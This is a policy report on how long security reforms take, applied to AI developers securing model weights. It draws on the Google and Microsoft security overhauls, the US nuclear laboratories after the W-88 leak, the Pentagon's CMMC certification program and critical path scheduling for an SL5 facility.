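| Change | Time taken |
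|---|---|
| Microsoft revokes the stolen key and fixes the flaw | 17 days from the State Department's warning |
| Google makes its first improvements after Aurora | About four weeks or less |
| Google moves half of its devices, with web applications already behind the proxy | Less than a year |
| Google checks a certificate on every device that joins its network | Years |
| Google bases network access on trust tiers | Several more years |
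| Microsoft completes the Secure Future Initiative | Unfinished after 32 months |
| Google completes BeyondCorp | About ten years |

Engineers could make most of the quick changes centrally, without first finding everything that depended on the old system. The slow changes required an inventory of those dependencies, because nobody can safely switch off an old login method without knowing which programs still use it, and both companies had incomplete records.

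The upgrades also took longer because teams depended on each other. To put certificates on Google's devices, the security team had to build a system that issued them, a separate team for each operating system had to install them, and network engineers had to upgrade the switches. The teams worked in parallel, but Google could not enforce the rule until all of them had finished. A company whose services all check tokens with one shared software library can fix a flaw in that check once. Microsoft's services used different libraries, which the Cyber Safety Review Board says made the emergency repair much more complex.

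The last part of a migration is slow because of exceptions. At Google, each difficult application needed its own diagnosis and sometimes a new tool. Google moved the first half of its devices within a year largely because those were the easy ones, so that pace is not a reliable guide to how long the second half took.

Product deadlines compete with security work, because the engineers who know how to fix an old service are usually the ones building its next version. Google reduced this conflict by designing a proxy that required little work from product teams. Microsoft assigned a very large number of engineers and still had not finished, which suggests that labour was not the only constraint.

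### How far this applies to a young AI developer

A developer founded in the last decade or so would probably need far less than ten years. Adkins told Naraine that a new company can get this kind of security by default because it can buy what Google had to invent, while a company more than about ten years old faces a long process. A young developer also has no 20-year-old identity system to replace. Google DeepMind, whose safety framework ties security to model capability, is part of a company that has already done this work.

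Fast growth reduces the advantage. Suppose a developer has 300 internal tools that would fail under new access rules, and its engineers can fix 20 a month. If staff build 15 more such tools a month, the backlog shrinks by only five a month and takes five years to clear. If every new tool has to follow the rules from the start, the same engineers finish in 15 months. Google reversed its default for much the same reason. A developer should probably apply the rules to new tools by default from the beginning, even if it has to grant many exceptions. It should also inspect the computers of any company it buys before connecting them, because Storm-0558 got into Microsoft's network through an acquisition.

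AI developers also have fewer people to spare. A team of 200 security engineers would need more than 150 years to match the work Microsoft had put in by April 2025. A young developer has far less to repair, so it needs to do only a small fraction of that work. But much of it falls to the engineers responsible for each tool, and at an AI developer many of them also build the models.

Google's proxy handled web applications and remote command lines well but had trouble with shared network drives and unusual connections. AI research relies heavily on shared storage and fast links between machines, so a larger share of an AI developer's tools may have these problems than at Google. If so, moving half of the developer's devices within a year would be optimistic for research staff, though not for staff who work mainly in a browser.

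BeyondCorp also differs from the strictest protection for weights. Google made its internal applications reachable from the public internet, behind gateways, whereas the SL5 draft keeps protected models on an isolated network. A developer can use the first approach for ordinary office work and the second for weights, and a good device inventory helps with both. But Google's experience is little help in estimating how long it takes to isolate a research network that is already in use.

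AI may shorten some of the work. Microsoft has built a system of AI agents that examines a cloud service's code, login settings and network connections together to find weaknesses that a review of any one of them would miss. Microsoft's engineers confirmed more than 90% of the findings. A similar system could probably speed up the inventory, which took so much effort at Google, but it would be less help in persuading a research team to give up a tool it relies on.

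The biggest difference is that an AI developer has to start the work before a theft. Google and Microsoft began their overhauls after one and could still limit the damage, but a developer can't recall stolen weights. It therefore has to take on the slow, disruptive part of the work without an intrusion to convince its staff and managers that it is necessary. At Microsoft, technical difficulties and a cloud outage were enough to keep a single key valid for more than two years after its planned retirement.

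## Security reform at US nuclear weapons laboratories

The laboratories that design US nuclear weapons took decades to fix security weaknesses they knew about. The main ones are Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, which the Department of Energy owns and contractors run. Like AI developers, they employ elite scientists, many of them foreign-born, who are used to discussing their work openly. Their most valuable secrets are also largely computer files and know-how, and nobody can undo the loss once a foreign state has a weapon design.

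The laboratories also depend on foreign scientists. They received 7,600 visits from foreign scientists in 1998, about a third from countries the Department of Energy considered an intelligence threat, according to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1999), a group of outside advisers. The Board's panel investigating the laboratories, led by former senator Warren Rudman, thought some of these scientists were almost irreplaceable.

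### The 1998 directive

In 1995 an informant gave the CIA a secret Chinese document with details of several US warheads, including the W-88, the most advanced. The CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had sent the informant, but its analysts still judged the US design information genuine. Energy Department officials fully briefed President Clinton's national security adviser in July 1997. In February 1998 Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 61, which reorganised the department's counterintelligence.

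*Presidential Decision Directive No. 61*, the unclassified summary from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, describes a new counterintelligence office under a senior FBI official with direct access to the Energy Secretary. The Energy Department also had to write counterintelligence goals and performance measures into the laboratories' contracts. The Rudman panel's dates show how long each step took.

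| Step | Date | Time since the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton signs the directive | 11 February 1998 | |
| The new counterintelligence director starts work | 1 April 1998 | 7 weeks |
| The director's study reaches the department's leadership | 1 July 1998 | Under 5 months |
| The Energy Secretary sends an action plan to the White House | 13 November 1998 | 9 months |
| The laboratories receive the implementation plan | 4 March 1999 | Nearly 13 months |
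| The department reports that it has substantially met the requirements | Mid-June 1999 | 16 months |

The longest delay came after the study was finished. According to the House select committee report *PRC Theft of U.S. Thermonuclear Warhead Design Information* (1999), chaired by Christopher Cox, the Secretary had 30 days to respond. But Federico Peña had resigned as Secretary the day before the study arrived, and his successor, Bill Richardson, did not take office until mid-August. Officials also argued over which laboratories the program should cover and whether to use polygraphs. The Rudman panel heard that some of them said "It won't work" and refused to help.

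Funding increased faster. The department spent only $2.3 million on counterintelligence in fiscal year 1997, a third less than budgeted. In March 1999, President Clinton said that the budget had risen from $2 million to $31 million since 1995 (Clinton, 1999, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). But the Cox committee expected the program to remain inadequate until at least 2000, partly because the department still had to build up its staff of analysts and investigators. The actual lead time was therefore longer than the 16 months in the table.

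### The Cox and Rudman reports

The Cox committee finished its classified report in January 1999 and published a declassified version in May. The committee concluded that China had stolen classified information on every warhead then deployed on US intercontinental missiles, and that Chinese spies almost certainly still had access to the laboratories.

Critics thought this overstated the evidence. The Arms Control Association's *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective* points out that the only design data known to be lost concerned two warheads, the W-70 and the W-88. For the others, China had obtained classified information but no known designs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, the intelligence agencies judged that espionage had "probably accelerated" China's development of future weapons. The source of the leak was also unclear. The Rudman panel noted that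 key W-88 data had been available to many government and military bodies since at least 1983, so the thief might not have worked at a laboratory.

Rudman's panel found enough other weaknesses to justify reform whether or not the theft was solved. In 90 days, the panel and its staff interviewed more than 100 witnesses and reviewed more than 700 documents. They found that laboratories had granted clearances for convenience, in some cases to shorten an employee's walk from the car. When one laboratory was told to monitor its outgoing email, it checked the messages but not the attachments.

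The delay was clearest in computer security. In 1986 department inspectors warned one laboratory that users could relabel a secret file as unclassified and move it to the open part of the computer system without detection. In April 1999 Richardson confirmed that someone had moved secret weapons codes to an unclassified system at Los Alamos. He had the laboratories shut down their computer systems for weeks to improve security, but in June the panel found that an employee could still copy weapons secrets to a tape and walk out with it. The panel doubted that a lack of money explained the delay, because the department's annual budget was $18 billion.

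The panel blamed a confused chain of command and a culture that disregarded security. Sandia had answered to nine security organisations within the department. Officials usually answered "It depends" when the panel asked who they reported to. Staff who disliked a reform could also wait for its sponsor to leave, because Energy Secretaries stayed for an average of about two and a half years. A task force recommended reforms in 1990, but they largely disappeared under the next administration. A deputy secretary drew up another list in 1996, and the department dropped it after he left.

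The panel contrasted the laboratories with the National Reconnaissance Office, which buys and operates US spy satellites. At the office, each satellite program's managers are also responsible for its security, and security staff add their requirements during planning. A senior CIA official called the office's security system the best in the government. However, the office works mostly with defence contractors, who are more used to secrecy than academic physicists are.

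### The Wen Ho Lee case

The investigation of the W-88 leak focused on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born US citizen who worked in the Los Alamos division that designed warheads. The Attorney General's Review Team, led by the federal prosecutor Randy Bellows, reviewed the investigation in 2000 and found it flawed in almost every important respect. At the start, Energy Department staff had misrepresented to the FBI the evidence of a leak. The FBI then gave the case to one agent, who also had other work. Bellows wrote that investigators spent years "investigating the wrong crime", according to the FAS Project on Government Secrecy (2001).

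Investigators also left Lee's access in place, at first because the FBI did not want to alert him. On 12 August 1997 the FBI's director told the department that it no longer needed to consider the investigation when deciding what Lee could see. Restricting one employee's access takes perhaps a day, but the department changed nothing for 16 months, until its new counterintelligence chief found out in December 1998.

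Meanwhile, the FBI did not search Lee's computer files, although it could have at any time from 1996, and perhaps from 1994. Lee had been copying secret weapons codes to an open system and to tapes, and made one of the most significant copies in 1997. The FBI discovered the copying only after Lee agreed to an office search in March 1999, the month the laboratory fired him.

In December 1999 prosecutors charged Lee with 59 counts of mishandling secrets, but never with passing anything to China. Thirty-nine of the counts carried a possible life sentence. The government told the judge that releasing Lee would endanger the nation, and held him for 278 days, mostly in solitary confinement. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count and went free. Prosecutors said the deal was the best way to learn what had happened to the tapes, because it required Lee to answer questions under oath. ABC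 News' *Wen Ho Lee Freed After Guilty Plea* reports that the judge, James Parker, apologised to Lee and said that senior officials had "embarrassed our entire nation". Attorney General Janet Reno defended the decision to prosecute.

Whether officials singled Lee out because of race is disputed. The Attorney General's Review Team rejected that claim. After the case, a department task force collected many reports of bias against Asian and Asian American scientists at the laboratories, but in 2001 the department's inspector general found no bias (Glanz 2001, *Investigation Finds No Bias Against Asians in U.S. Labs*). These findings may be compatible, since colleagues can treat someone with suspicion without that suspicion showing in official decisions. The perception of bias mattered for recruitment either way, and some Asian American academic groups urged scientists not to take jobs at the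 laboratories.

### Polygraphs

Polygraph screening was one of the quickest reforms to start, but it took longer to correct than most. The Department of Energy began screening about 800 employees in March 1999. That autumn Congress extended the program to 13,000, although Energy Secretary Bill Richardson argued that 800 were enough, and the planned total later passed 20,000. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* records that scientists at the laboratories objected throughout that the method had little scientific support.

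The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) largely agreed with them. It reviewed 57 studies of polygraphs used to investigate specific incidents, typically mock crimes, and found that the test distinguished lies from truth well above chance but far from perfectly. Polygraphs are probably less accurate in screening, because a vague question, such as whether someone has ever revealed a secret, can be hard to answer even honestly. Spies may also learn to manipulate their responses.

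The Council illustrated the problem with 10,000 employees, of whom 10 are spies, and a test more accurate than the evidence supports.

| Setting of the test | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive enough to catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
| Strict enough to avoid most false alarms | 2 | 8 | 39 |

On the sensitive setting, about 200 loyal employees fail the polygraph for each spy who fails. The Council concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate to rely on for screening employees. It accepted that polygraphs might deter some people or prompt confessions, but only because people believe they work. It also warned that overconfidence in the test could lead agencies to relax other checks. The Lee case shows how this can happen. The contractor who tested Lee in December 1998 reported that he had passed, but the department's own polygraph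 manager and the FBI later rejected that reading.

The American Polygraph Association disagrees. It cites studies that found accuracy between 80% and 98%, and argues that screening relies on the same bodily responses. But even if the test were 98% accurate and misjudged only 2% of loyal employees, it would falsely accuse about 200 of them in the search for the 10 spies.

In October 2006 the department stopped routine screening and began requiring a specific cause, though it kept random tests. It expected the new rules to cover 2,000 to 2,500 people. The mass program had run for more than seven years, including three years after the Council's finding.

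The same arithmetic applies to software that an AI developer might use to flag suspicious behaviour. If the developer had 3,000 staff, three of them spies, a tool as accurate as the Council's sensitive test would flag about 480 loyal employees. Checking them at 50 a month would take nearly ten months.

### Disks, drives and contracts

The laboratories kept having trouble with removable media such as disks, tapes and drives. In May 2000, as a wildfire approached Los Alamos, staff found that two hard drives with nuclear weapons data were missing from a vault, but they waited about three weeks to tell senior managers. The drives turned up behind a photocopier in June. Howard Baker and Lee Hamilton, two former members of Congress whom Richardson asked to investigate, reported that the Wen Ho Lee case, the fire and the missing drives had badly damaged morale and productivity. Fear of punishment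 may explain some of the delay in reporting the loss, although nobody has proved that.

In July 2004 Los Alamos could not find two disks listed in its inventory. A laser had also just injured an intern's eye, and the director stopped nearly all work at the laboratory. Some of it did not resume until early 2005. By then investigators had concluded that the disks had never existed and that staff had only created bar codes for them and entered these in the inventory. The laboratory estimated the cost of the shutdown at about $121 million, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that now oversaw it, put the figure as high as $370 million.

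Some errors are inevitable in a large inventory. If a laboratory tracks 50,000 disks and one record in 10,000 is wrong, it will have about five false entries. The laboratory could not function if it shut down for each one, but ignoring them could hide a theft. Reducing the number of disks is a better solution. Two months before the shutdown, Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham had announced a plan to do that with diskless workstations, which keep secret files on a central server and leave an employee no disk to take out of the building.

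Abraham allowed five years for the change, so even on schedule it would have finished in 2009, a decade after the Rudman panel warned about tapes. The laboratories had to move old programs and data to central servers without interrupting weapons work. A young AI developer can avoid much of this migration by keeping model weights off employees' machines from the start.

Changing who ran the laboratories took almost as long. The University of California had managed Los Alamos since 1943. After a competition, a consortium of the university, the engineering company Bechtel and others took over in June 2006, more than eight years after the directive required counterintelligence goals to be added to the contracts. A new contractor can replace senior managers and tie fees to performance, but it inherits most of the staff and their habits. In October 2006, police on a drugs call found secret Los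 Alamos documents and a USB drive in the home of a former subcontractor's employee.

### What the new agency changed

The Rudman panel had concluded that the department could not reform itself, and recommended moving weapons work to a more independent agency. Congress passed a law creating the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which Clinton signed in October 1999, four months after the panel reported. The NNSA opened in March 2000 as a semi-autonomous agency within the department, still under the Energy Secretary. At first Clinton had Richardson, the Energy Secretary, run the NNSA as well, which removed some of the independence the agency was meant to have.

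The reorganisation law, which took four months to pass, also divided counterintelligence between the department and the NNSA, only a year and a half after the 1998 directive had put it in one office. The Congressional Research Service (2003) reported continuing doubts about whether two offices could work effectively. After repeated requests from the department, Congress agreed to reunite them in 2006, about seven years after dividing them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Reform at the Department of Energy* (2009).

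An embarrassing later failure was in physical security, which the Rudman panel had considered the laboratories' strength. On 28 July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, broke into the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. They cut through several fences and reached the outer wall of a building that stored highly enriched uranium. The building was about two years old and had cost roughly $549 million, but a security camera covering the area was broken and the guards had grown used to false alarms.

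Congress then ordered a review of the whole nuclear weapons enterprise, led by Norman Augustine, a former defence executive, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral. Augustine told Congress in 2014 that the structure had not produced "the effective operational system that Congress intended", as ExchangeMonitor reports. He also described mistrust between the NNSA and the laboratories, and said that decisions by the people responsible for the work were often ignored or overturned, according to Nextgov's *U.S. Nuclear Security Agency Has 'Failed,' Advisory Panel Says* (2014). Rudman had made very similar complaints 15 years earlier. The review's final conclusion was that the governance structures were "inefficient and ineffective", as quoted in the National Academies' *Summary from the Study's First Report*.

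On this evidence, the 1999 reorganisation failed to give the laboratories clear lines of authority. The review covered the management of the whole enterprise, not just security, so it does not rule out that secrets became safer. *Interim Report of the Congressional Advisory Panel* (Augustine and Mies, 2014) also states that the viability of the US nuclear deterrent was not in question. The NNSA has since taken steps to address the report's criticisms, according to a National Academies panel that Congress set up in 2016 to follow its progress.

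### Resistance or punishment

One explanation for this record is that nobody had enough authority to make scientists and officials comply. It accounts well for the years before 1998, when the laboratories ignored warnings even though there were no harsh measures for staff to resent. It also fits the slow response to the 1998 directive. The Cox committee described one case in which laboratory scientists met foreign colleagues at a Holiday Inn in Albuquerque to avoid the laboratory's security procedures. Supporters of this view can also argue that creating the NNSA never tested their remedy, because authority remained divided.

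Another explanation is that the government acted hastily and punished people, which lost it trust without making secrets much safer. This fits the years after 1998 better. Mass polygraph screening led to accusations against loyal people and was unlikely to find spies. Lee's solitary confinement and the 2004 shutdown also did much more visible harm than good. Security depends on staff reporting lost drives and odd approaches from strangers, and they are less likely to do so if they expect an interrogation. However, outsiders can't see the thefts that stricter rules prevented, so the benefits may be larger than they appear.

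Each explanation is probably right, but about different measures. The laboratories needed firmer authority over ordinary matters, such as who could copy files or keep a clearance. Officials used their authority most forcefully on polygraphs and on a suspect they had chosen too early, where the evidence was weakest. An AI developer could be strict about access and copying but cautious about accusing individuals. If it removes someone's access during an inquiry, it should make removal routine and reversible so that it does not imply guilt.

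### How long habits take to change

The record gives no precise lead time for cultural change. The department took 16 months to set up its counterintelligence program on paper, and 15 years after the founding of the NNSA reviewers still found mistrust. The reforms kept restarting, so the second figure doesn't show how long cultural change takes. As an illustration, if changing habits takes five years of steady effort and each leader stays two and a half years, at least two leaders in a row have to want the change.

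Most AI developers have a simpler chain of command than the Energy Department, and some have had the same chief executive for years, so they can probably carry out security reforms faster. But their researchers have more power to resist rules they dislike, because they can leave for a competitor within weeks.

The evidence also overrepresents failures. Congress and presidents order reviews after scandals, so the laboratories' ordinary successes left fewer public records. Much of the evidence on actual espionage is still secret. The Rudman panel wrote during a political controversy and relied heavily on anonymous officials, some of whom may have been settling old disputes. The evidence covers only a few laboratories, all under one department that the panel considered unusually dysfunctional.

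Even so, a developer would be unwise to wait until the new building is ready before trying to change its staff's habits. Technical controls make security less dependent on attitudes, since a workstation without a drive works the same way whether or not its user cares about security. But people still decide whether to report a lost drive, question a stranger or discuss a method over dinner. Protecting algorithmic insights depends especially on such decisions, so a developer that wants to protect them should treat cultural change as a long-lead item. It could begin by asking researchers to help design the rules, because they know which restrictions would stop their work and which workarounds their colleagues would use.

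## Cybersecurity rules for US defence contractors

The Energy Department owned its laboratories and still took years to change how they handled secrets. The Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) has less control over its suppliers, about 200,000 private companies whose security it influences mainly through contract terms. Its record over the past ten years gives a rough idea of how long it takes for a security requirement to become verified practice across an industry.

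### From the contract clause to the suspension

The Department of Defense began working with selected companies to protect sensitive information in 2007, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), but the government set no common controls until 2016. Since then, a clause in defence contracts has required companies to apply 110 security controls from a NIST publication, SP 800-171. These include multifactor login, limits on access, activity logs and prompt patching. Companies had until the end of 2017 to put the controls in place.

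In July 2019 the department's inspector general reported that contractors were not applying the controls consistently. Congress then told the department to develop a consistent framework by 1 February 2020, according to a Department of Defense rule notice (2024). The resulting framework, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), requires a company to show that it meets the controls before it can win a contract. The later dates in the table come mostly from the final contract rule, the Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2025), and from CSIAC's *The CMMC Transition and Its Cybersecurity Implications*.

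| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2016 | The contract clause requires the 110 controls |
| End of 2017 | Deadline for contractors to apply them |
| July 2019 | The inspector general finds inconsistent compliance |
| January 2020 | The department issues the first version of CMMC, with five levels |
| September 2020 | It publishes an interim rule, which takes effect two months later |
| November 2021 | It announces a simpler version with three levels |
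| December 2023 | It proposes a rule to establish the new program |
| October 2024 | It publishes the final program rule |
| September 2025 | It publishes the final contract rule |
| 10 November 2025 | Self-assessments begin, as the start of a three-year phase-in |
| 13 July 2026 | The department suspends the next phase, outside assessments |
| 10 November 2026 | Outside assessments were due to become a general requirement |

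The November 2026 phase did not begin as planned. The Department of War's July announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), said that compliance costs were forcing innovative companies out of defence work. The department gave a task force 60 days to recommend reforms. Byte Back (2026), a law blog, reports that a companion memo told officials to remove the outside-assessment requirement from new solicitations and existing contracts. Companies must still apply the controls and assess themselves. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps by late October.

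The latest count of certified firms comes from The Cyber AB (2026), the non-profit that accredits CMMC's outside assessors. It told the department in August that those assessors had certified about 2,000 contractors since early 2025. That is roughly 100 a month, so the total might have reached 2,300 by 10 November if the suspension had not reduced demand. Nearly nine years after the original deadline, outside assessors had verified the controls at about 1% of the department's suppliers. That figure makes the program look worse than it was, because many of the 200,000 companies never needed an outside assessment.

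### How certification works

At Level 1, companies handle only basic contract information that is not meant for the public. They apply 15 controls and assess themselves every year. Level 2 covers controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but agencies must still safeguard, such as some technical data about naval nuclear propulsion. These companies apply all 110 controls. They need an outside assessment every three years if the information is defence-related, and otherwise they can assess themselves. Level 3 adds 24 controls against state-level hackers, and a government team assesses the companies.

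A company that needs an outside assessment hires an accredited organisation, which must have passed a government assessment. The assessors break the 110 controls down into 320 objectives and look for evidence of each. The result goes into a government database, which a contracting officer must check before awarding a contract. The company must also affirm each year that it still complies.

A company with a few unfinished controls can get conditional status if it submits a plan with milestones. It can win contracts in the meantime but must finish the controls within 180 days. Without this limit, a company could renew its plan every year and never finish.

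The main penalty for lying about compliance comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue contractors for up to three times its losses, plus fines. Whether this deters a dishonest company depends on the chance of getting caught. If the controls would cost a company $500,000 and a successful lawsuit would cost it $5 million, for example, lying saves it money on average unless the chance of a successful lawsuit is above 10%. The defence department has 200,000 suppliers and can inspect only a small fraction of them.

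The Cyber AB says that self-assessment failed even with this law in force. It has an interest in saying so because it runs the alternative, but the inspector general's audit also suggests this. MITRE (2024), a non-profit that does research for the government and has been through several government assessments, also called independent audits a "fundamental necessity".

Many wrong scores are probably honest mistakes. The Cyber AB found that its own self-assessment was less rigorous than the practice assessment and the government assessment that followed. It points out that security staff who report a failing to their managers are reporting on their own work. The False Claims Act punishes people who knowingly make false claims, so it does little to prevent scores that are merely optimistic.

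### Where the years went

Rulemaking took the longest. The department announced the simpler program on 17 November 2021, and the first phase began almost exactly four years later. The department took 25 months to propose a program rule and another ten to make it final. The matching contract rule took effect 13 months after that.

The department proposed the contract rule in August 2024, eight months after the program rule. If it had proposed both together and the contract rule had still needed 13 months of review, contracts might have included CMMC more than half a year sooner. Politics may also have added delay. In March 2025 a Pentagon official still had "a hope and a prayer" of finishing by the middle of the year, despite a new requirement to remove ten rules, according to Federal News Network's *DoD shepherds CMMC through Trump deregulatory initiative* (2025). The final rule came out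 that September.

The department used some of this time to improve the rules. An early draft required companies to report any "lapses in information security" within 72 hours, but the department dropped this requirement after several companies said they couldn't tell what counted as a lapse. The department moved faster with the interim rule of 2020, which took effect two months after publication, but companies objected to its complexity and cost, and the department redesigned the program within a year.

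The dispute over cost persists partly because the two sides count different things. GAO reports official estimates of $4,042 to $117,768 for an assessment, depending on its type. The Small Business Administration puts the cost of compliance at close to $600,000 for some firms, according to GovCon Wire's *DOW CMMC Phase II cyber requirements suspension*. Compliance includes applying the controls, which companies had promised to do by the end of 2017. A company that kept that promise should face mainly the cost of the assessment and paperwork, so the larger figure partly reflects how many companies had not applied the controls.

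Small businesses make up about three-quarters of the department's suppliers, and the cost is hardest on them. The Cyber AB responds that about 80% of its assessment organisations are small businesses that met the same 110 controls, but those businesses sell cybersecurity, and a machine shop that makes aircraft brackets may not employ anyone who works on it full-time. The obligations also pass down to subcontractors. A main contractor has no automated way to look up a subcontractor's certification, so it has to ask, and the subcontractor can decline to share the result.

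Companies also had trouble working out which data the rules covered. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that officials acknowledge the department marks controlled information inconsistently. AI developers would find it easy to identify model weights but much harder to identify algorithmic insights, which turn up in code, chat messages and slides.

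NIST published a new version of SP 800-171 in May 2024, but CMMC still uses the 2020 version. The bodies that train and test assessors told GAO they could need up to a year to update their materials after the department adopts a new version. A program that takes ten years to verify a list of controls will probably verify defences designed for older attacks.

### How long it would take to certify everyone

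The department had certified 633 assessors through a partner body by December 2025. GAO found that the department had no documented plan in case there were too few. Officials said that they couldn't control the number of assessors and could waive the requirement if necessary. GAO objected that waivers wouldn't fix the shortage and, if common, would defeat the purpose of the program. *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the shortage of assessors as one reason for the suspension.

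By August 2026, The Cyber AB had counted more than 1,100 assessors. If, for illustration, each assessment occupies three assessors for a month, they could complete about 370 assessments a month. The actual rate was only 100 a month, probably because most companies did not yet need a certificate.

The number of companies that need one is uncertain. The department estimated that 8,350 medium and large companies do, according to Mondaq's *CMMC 2.0 Department of Defense publishes final rule*. If small businesses make up three-quarters of the total here too, the total is about 33,400. The Small Business Administration says the program affects more than 100,000 small businesses, though many need only a self-assessment. The table therefore also includes an illustrative high figure of 80,000.

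| Companies needing a certificate | Time at 100 a month | Time with 1,100 assessors | Assessors needed to finish in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,350 | 7 years | 2 years | 700 |
| 33,400 | 28 years | 8 years | 2,800 |
| 80,000 | 67 years | 18 years | 6,700 |

A certificate lasts three years, so if certifying every company takes longer than that, they can never all be certified at once. At 100 certifications a month, no more than 3,600 companies would hold a valid certificate at any time.

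The number of assessors grew by about 60 a month between December and August. At that pace it would reach 2,800 around the end of 2028, when The Cyber AB expected to have enough, but would not reach 6,700 until 2034. Lead assessors may be a tighter limit. There were only 290 in December, and each needs at least five years of experience in cybersecurity, five in management and three in auditing, so a training course can't produce more of them quickly.

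Cost seems to be a smaller obstacle to the assessments themselves. Even at the highest official price of $117,768 each, assessing 33,400 companies would cost the whole industry about $3.9 billion every three years.

The suspension will probably make the shortage worse. People trained as assessors because the department said it would need them, and The Cyber AB warns that they could not endure another long pause after waiting three years for the rules. If they leave, the department will have to rebuild the workforce before it can end the suspension.

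Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, defends the change by saying that "compliance doesn't equal security", since an assessment covers one moment while attackers keep adapting, and that CMMC ignored the machinery on factory floors. Over half of the more than 1,100 responses to the department's request for comments supported the pause. Many respondents were companies that would otherwise have had to pay for an assessment, so this is weak evidence about whether the assessments work. Davies's point about timing is stronger, but it is a reason to check more often. During the pause the department relies on self-assessments and a limited number of government inspections, so it will learn less about most companies than it would have under CMMC.

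### RAND's study of security rules

Mitch and colleagues at RAND looked for lessons for AI developers in seven US programs that make companies follow security standards, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. In each case, the overseers had concluded that market forces alone would not produce enough security. The researchers found four elements that an effective program needs:

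- an organisation with the authority, money and expertise to run it
- clear security requirements
- a way to verify compliance
- penalties, or benefits that the overseer can withdraw

Programs that were weak in any of these had more frequent security gaps. This fits the defence contractors' experience well. They had requirements from 2016, but for most of the next decade the department had no working system for verifying compliance, so it could rarely use its penalties.

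RAND also recommends matching the requirements to each company's risk and capacity, and consulting the companies affected. It sets out four options for AI.

| Option | How it would work | Likely security | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Congress creates a regulator that inspects developers, tests their defences and can suspend operations | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers must pass an outside audit to sell to the government | Medium | Medium |
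| Industry certification | A consortium sets standards, and members that fail an audit lose their certificate | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Developers choose their own measures and get access to intelligence, vetting and government hackers | Low | Low |

RAND thinks the choice between strict government rules and a voluntary approach should depend mainly on how dangerous frontier AI is likely to become. Strict rules may be justified if it could cause a catastrophe, but a voluntary approach may be enough if the risks are more modest.

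These ratings don't account for speed. Self-regulation can start at once, and developers have already made voluntary security commitments. A consortium could start within months if its members agreed on a standard. Authorisation for federal use would go through the same procurement system in which CMMC took four years. A new regulator would need a law first, but that isn't necessarily slow. The National Nuclear Security Administration opened within a year of the Rudman report. Writing the regulator's rules would probably take longer than setting it up.

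Another weakness of authorisation for federal use is that the Defense Department is both the customer and the enforcer. In the July suspension, it backed down when enforcement threatened to reduce its choice of suppliers. It would have even more reason to back down if strict enforcement meant losing access to one of the two or three best AI models. A separate regulator would not have that conflict of interest.

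The options can also follow one another. Developers could form a consortium and let it inspect them now, while Congress considers a law. The regulator could then take over the consortium's tested standard and some of its experienced inspectors. The risk is that Congress sees the consortium as sufficient and never passes the law.

### Inspecting a handful of AI developers

The shortage of assessors would matter much less for frontier AI. If there were ten developers and each inspection took a team of ten people two months, five teams could inspect them all in four months. Those 50 inspectors would need to know how foreign intelligence services operate, which few CMMC assessors do, but the government could probably lend that many people for a few months.

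This advantage shrinks if inspectors also have to check suppliers, as the SL5 draft asks developers to do. Suppose the ten developers share 500 critical suppliers, including chip makers, cloud companies and maintenance firms. Five teams spending two weeks on each supplier would need nearly four years to check them all, so they would have to start with the few that can access the model weights.

Having fewer companies to regulate doesn't automatically make rulemaking faster, because an agency goes through the same drafting and review for ten companies as for 200,000. But the government could negotiate security terms with each frontier developer separately, which it could never do with every defence contractor. It could also issue an interim rule, as the department did in 2020, and could more easily consult ten companies beforehand to avoid a redesign.

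Defence contractors had a finished list of controls from the start, most of them ordinary security measures that any company could buy, but the SL5 standard and NIST's guidance for AI data centres are still drafts. A regulator could begin with the controls that experts already agree on. The Cyber AB found that multifactor login, access limits, logging and patching improved its own security the most, while much of the paperwork added little.

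Inspectors can also confirm only what a developer has already built. CMMC gives contractors 180 days to complete unfinished controls, which is reasonable for a missing login rule, but no developer could build a hardened data centre or obtain redesigned chips in that time. A rule for AI developers would need a separate deadline for each item with a long lead time, and earlier milestones that an inspector can check, such as a signed building contract, an order for transformers or a set of requirements sent to a chip maker.

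## Finding the critical path and ordering the work

To set separate deadlines for items with long lead times, a regulator or developer needs to know which of them hold up the others. A developer can put up a building, vet staff, order chips and rewrite software at the same time, so adding up the lead times would greatly overstate the wait. But some tasks can't start until others finish, so looking only at the longest lead time would understate it. The critical path method, developed by engineers in the late 1950s to schedule industrial projects, accounts for both the overlaps and the dependencies between tasks.

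### How to calculate it

The planner lists every task, estimates its duration and records which other tasks must finish first. Then the planner works forwards from the first day, starting each task as soon as everything it needs is ready:

earliest finish = latest of the earliest finishes of the tasks it needs + its own duration

The earliest finish of the last task is the shortest possible length of the project. Working backwards from that date gives the latest that each task can finish without delaying the project. The difference is the task's slack:

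slack = latest finish − earliest finish

Tasks with no slack make up the critical path. If any of them slips by a month, so does the whole project.

The table applies this to an illustrative SL5 project. The durations are in months and are round numbers, not a forecast. They assume that the site already has power and that the company accredits its own building.

| Task | Duration | Needs | Earliest finish | Latest finish | Slack |
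|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design the facility | 6 | | 6 | 15 | 9 |
| Build it | 18 | Facility design | 24 | 33 | 9 |
| Accredit it | 3 | Construction | 27 | 36 | 9 |
| Specify the accelerators | 12 | | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Take them from design to volume production | 24 | Specification | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| Install them | 6 | Accredited facility, accelerators | 42 | 42 | 0 |
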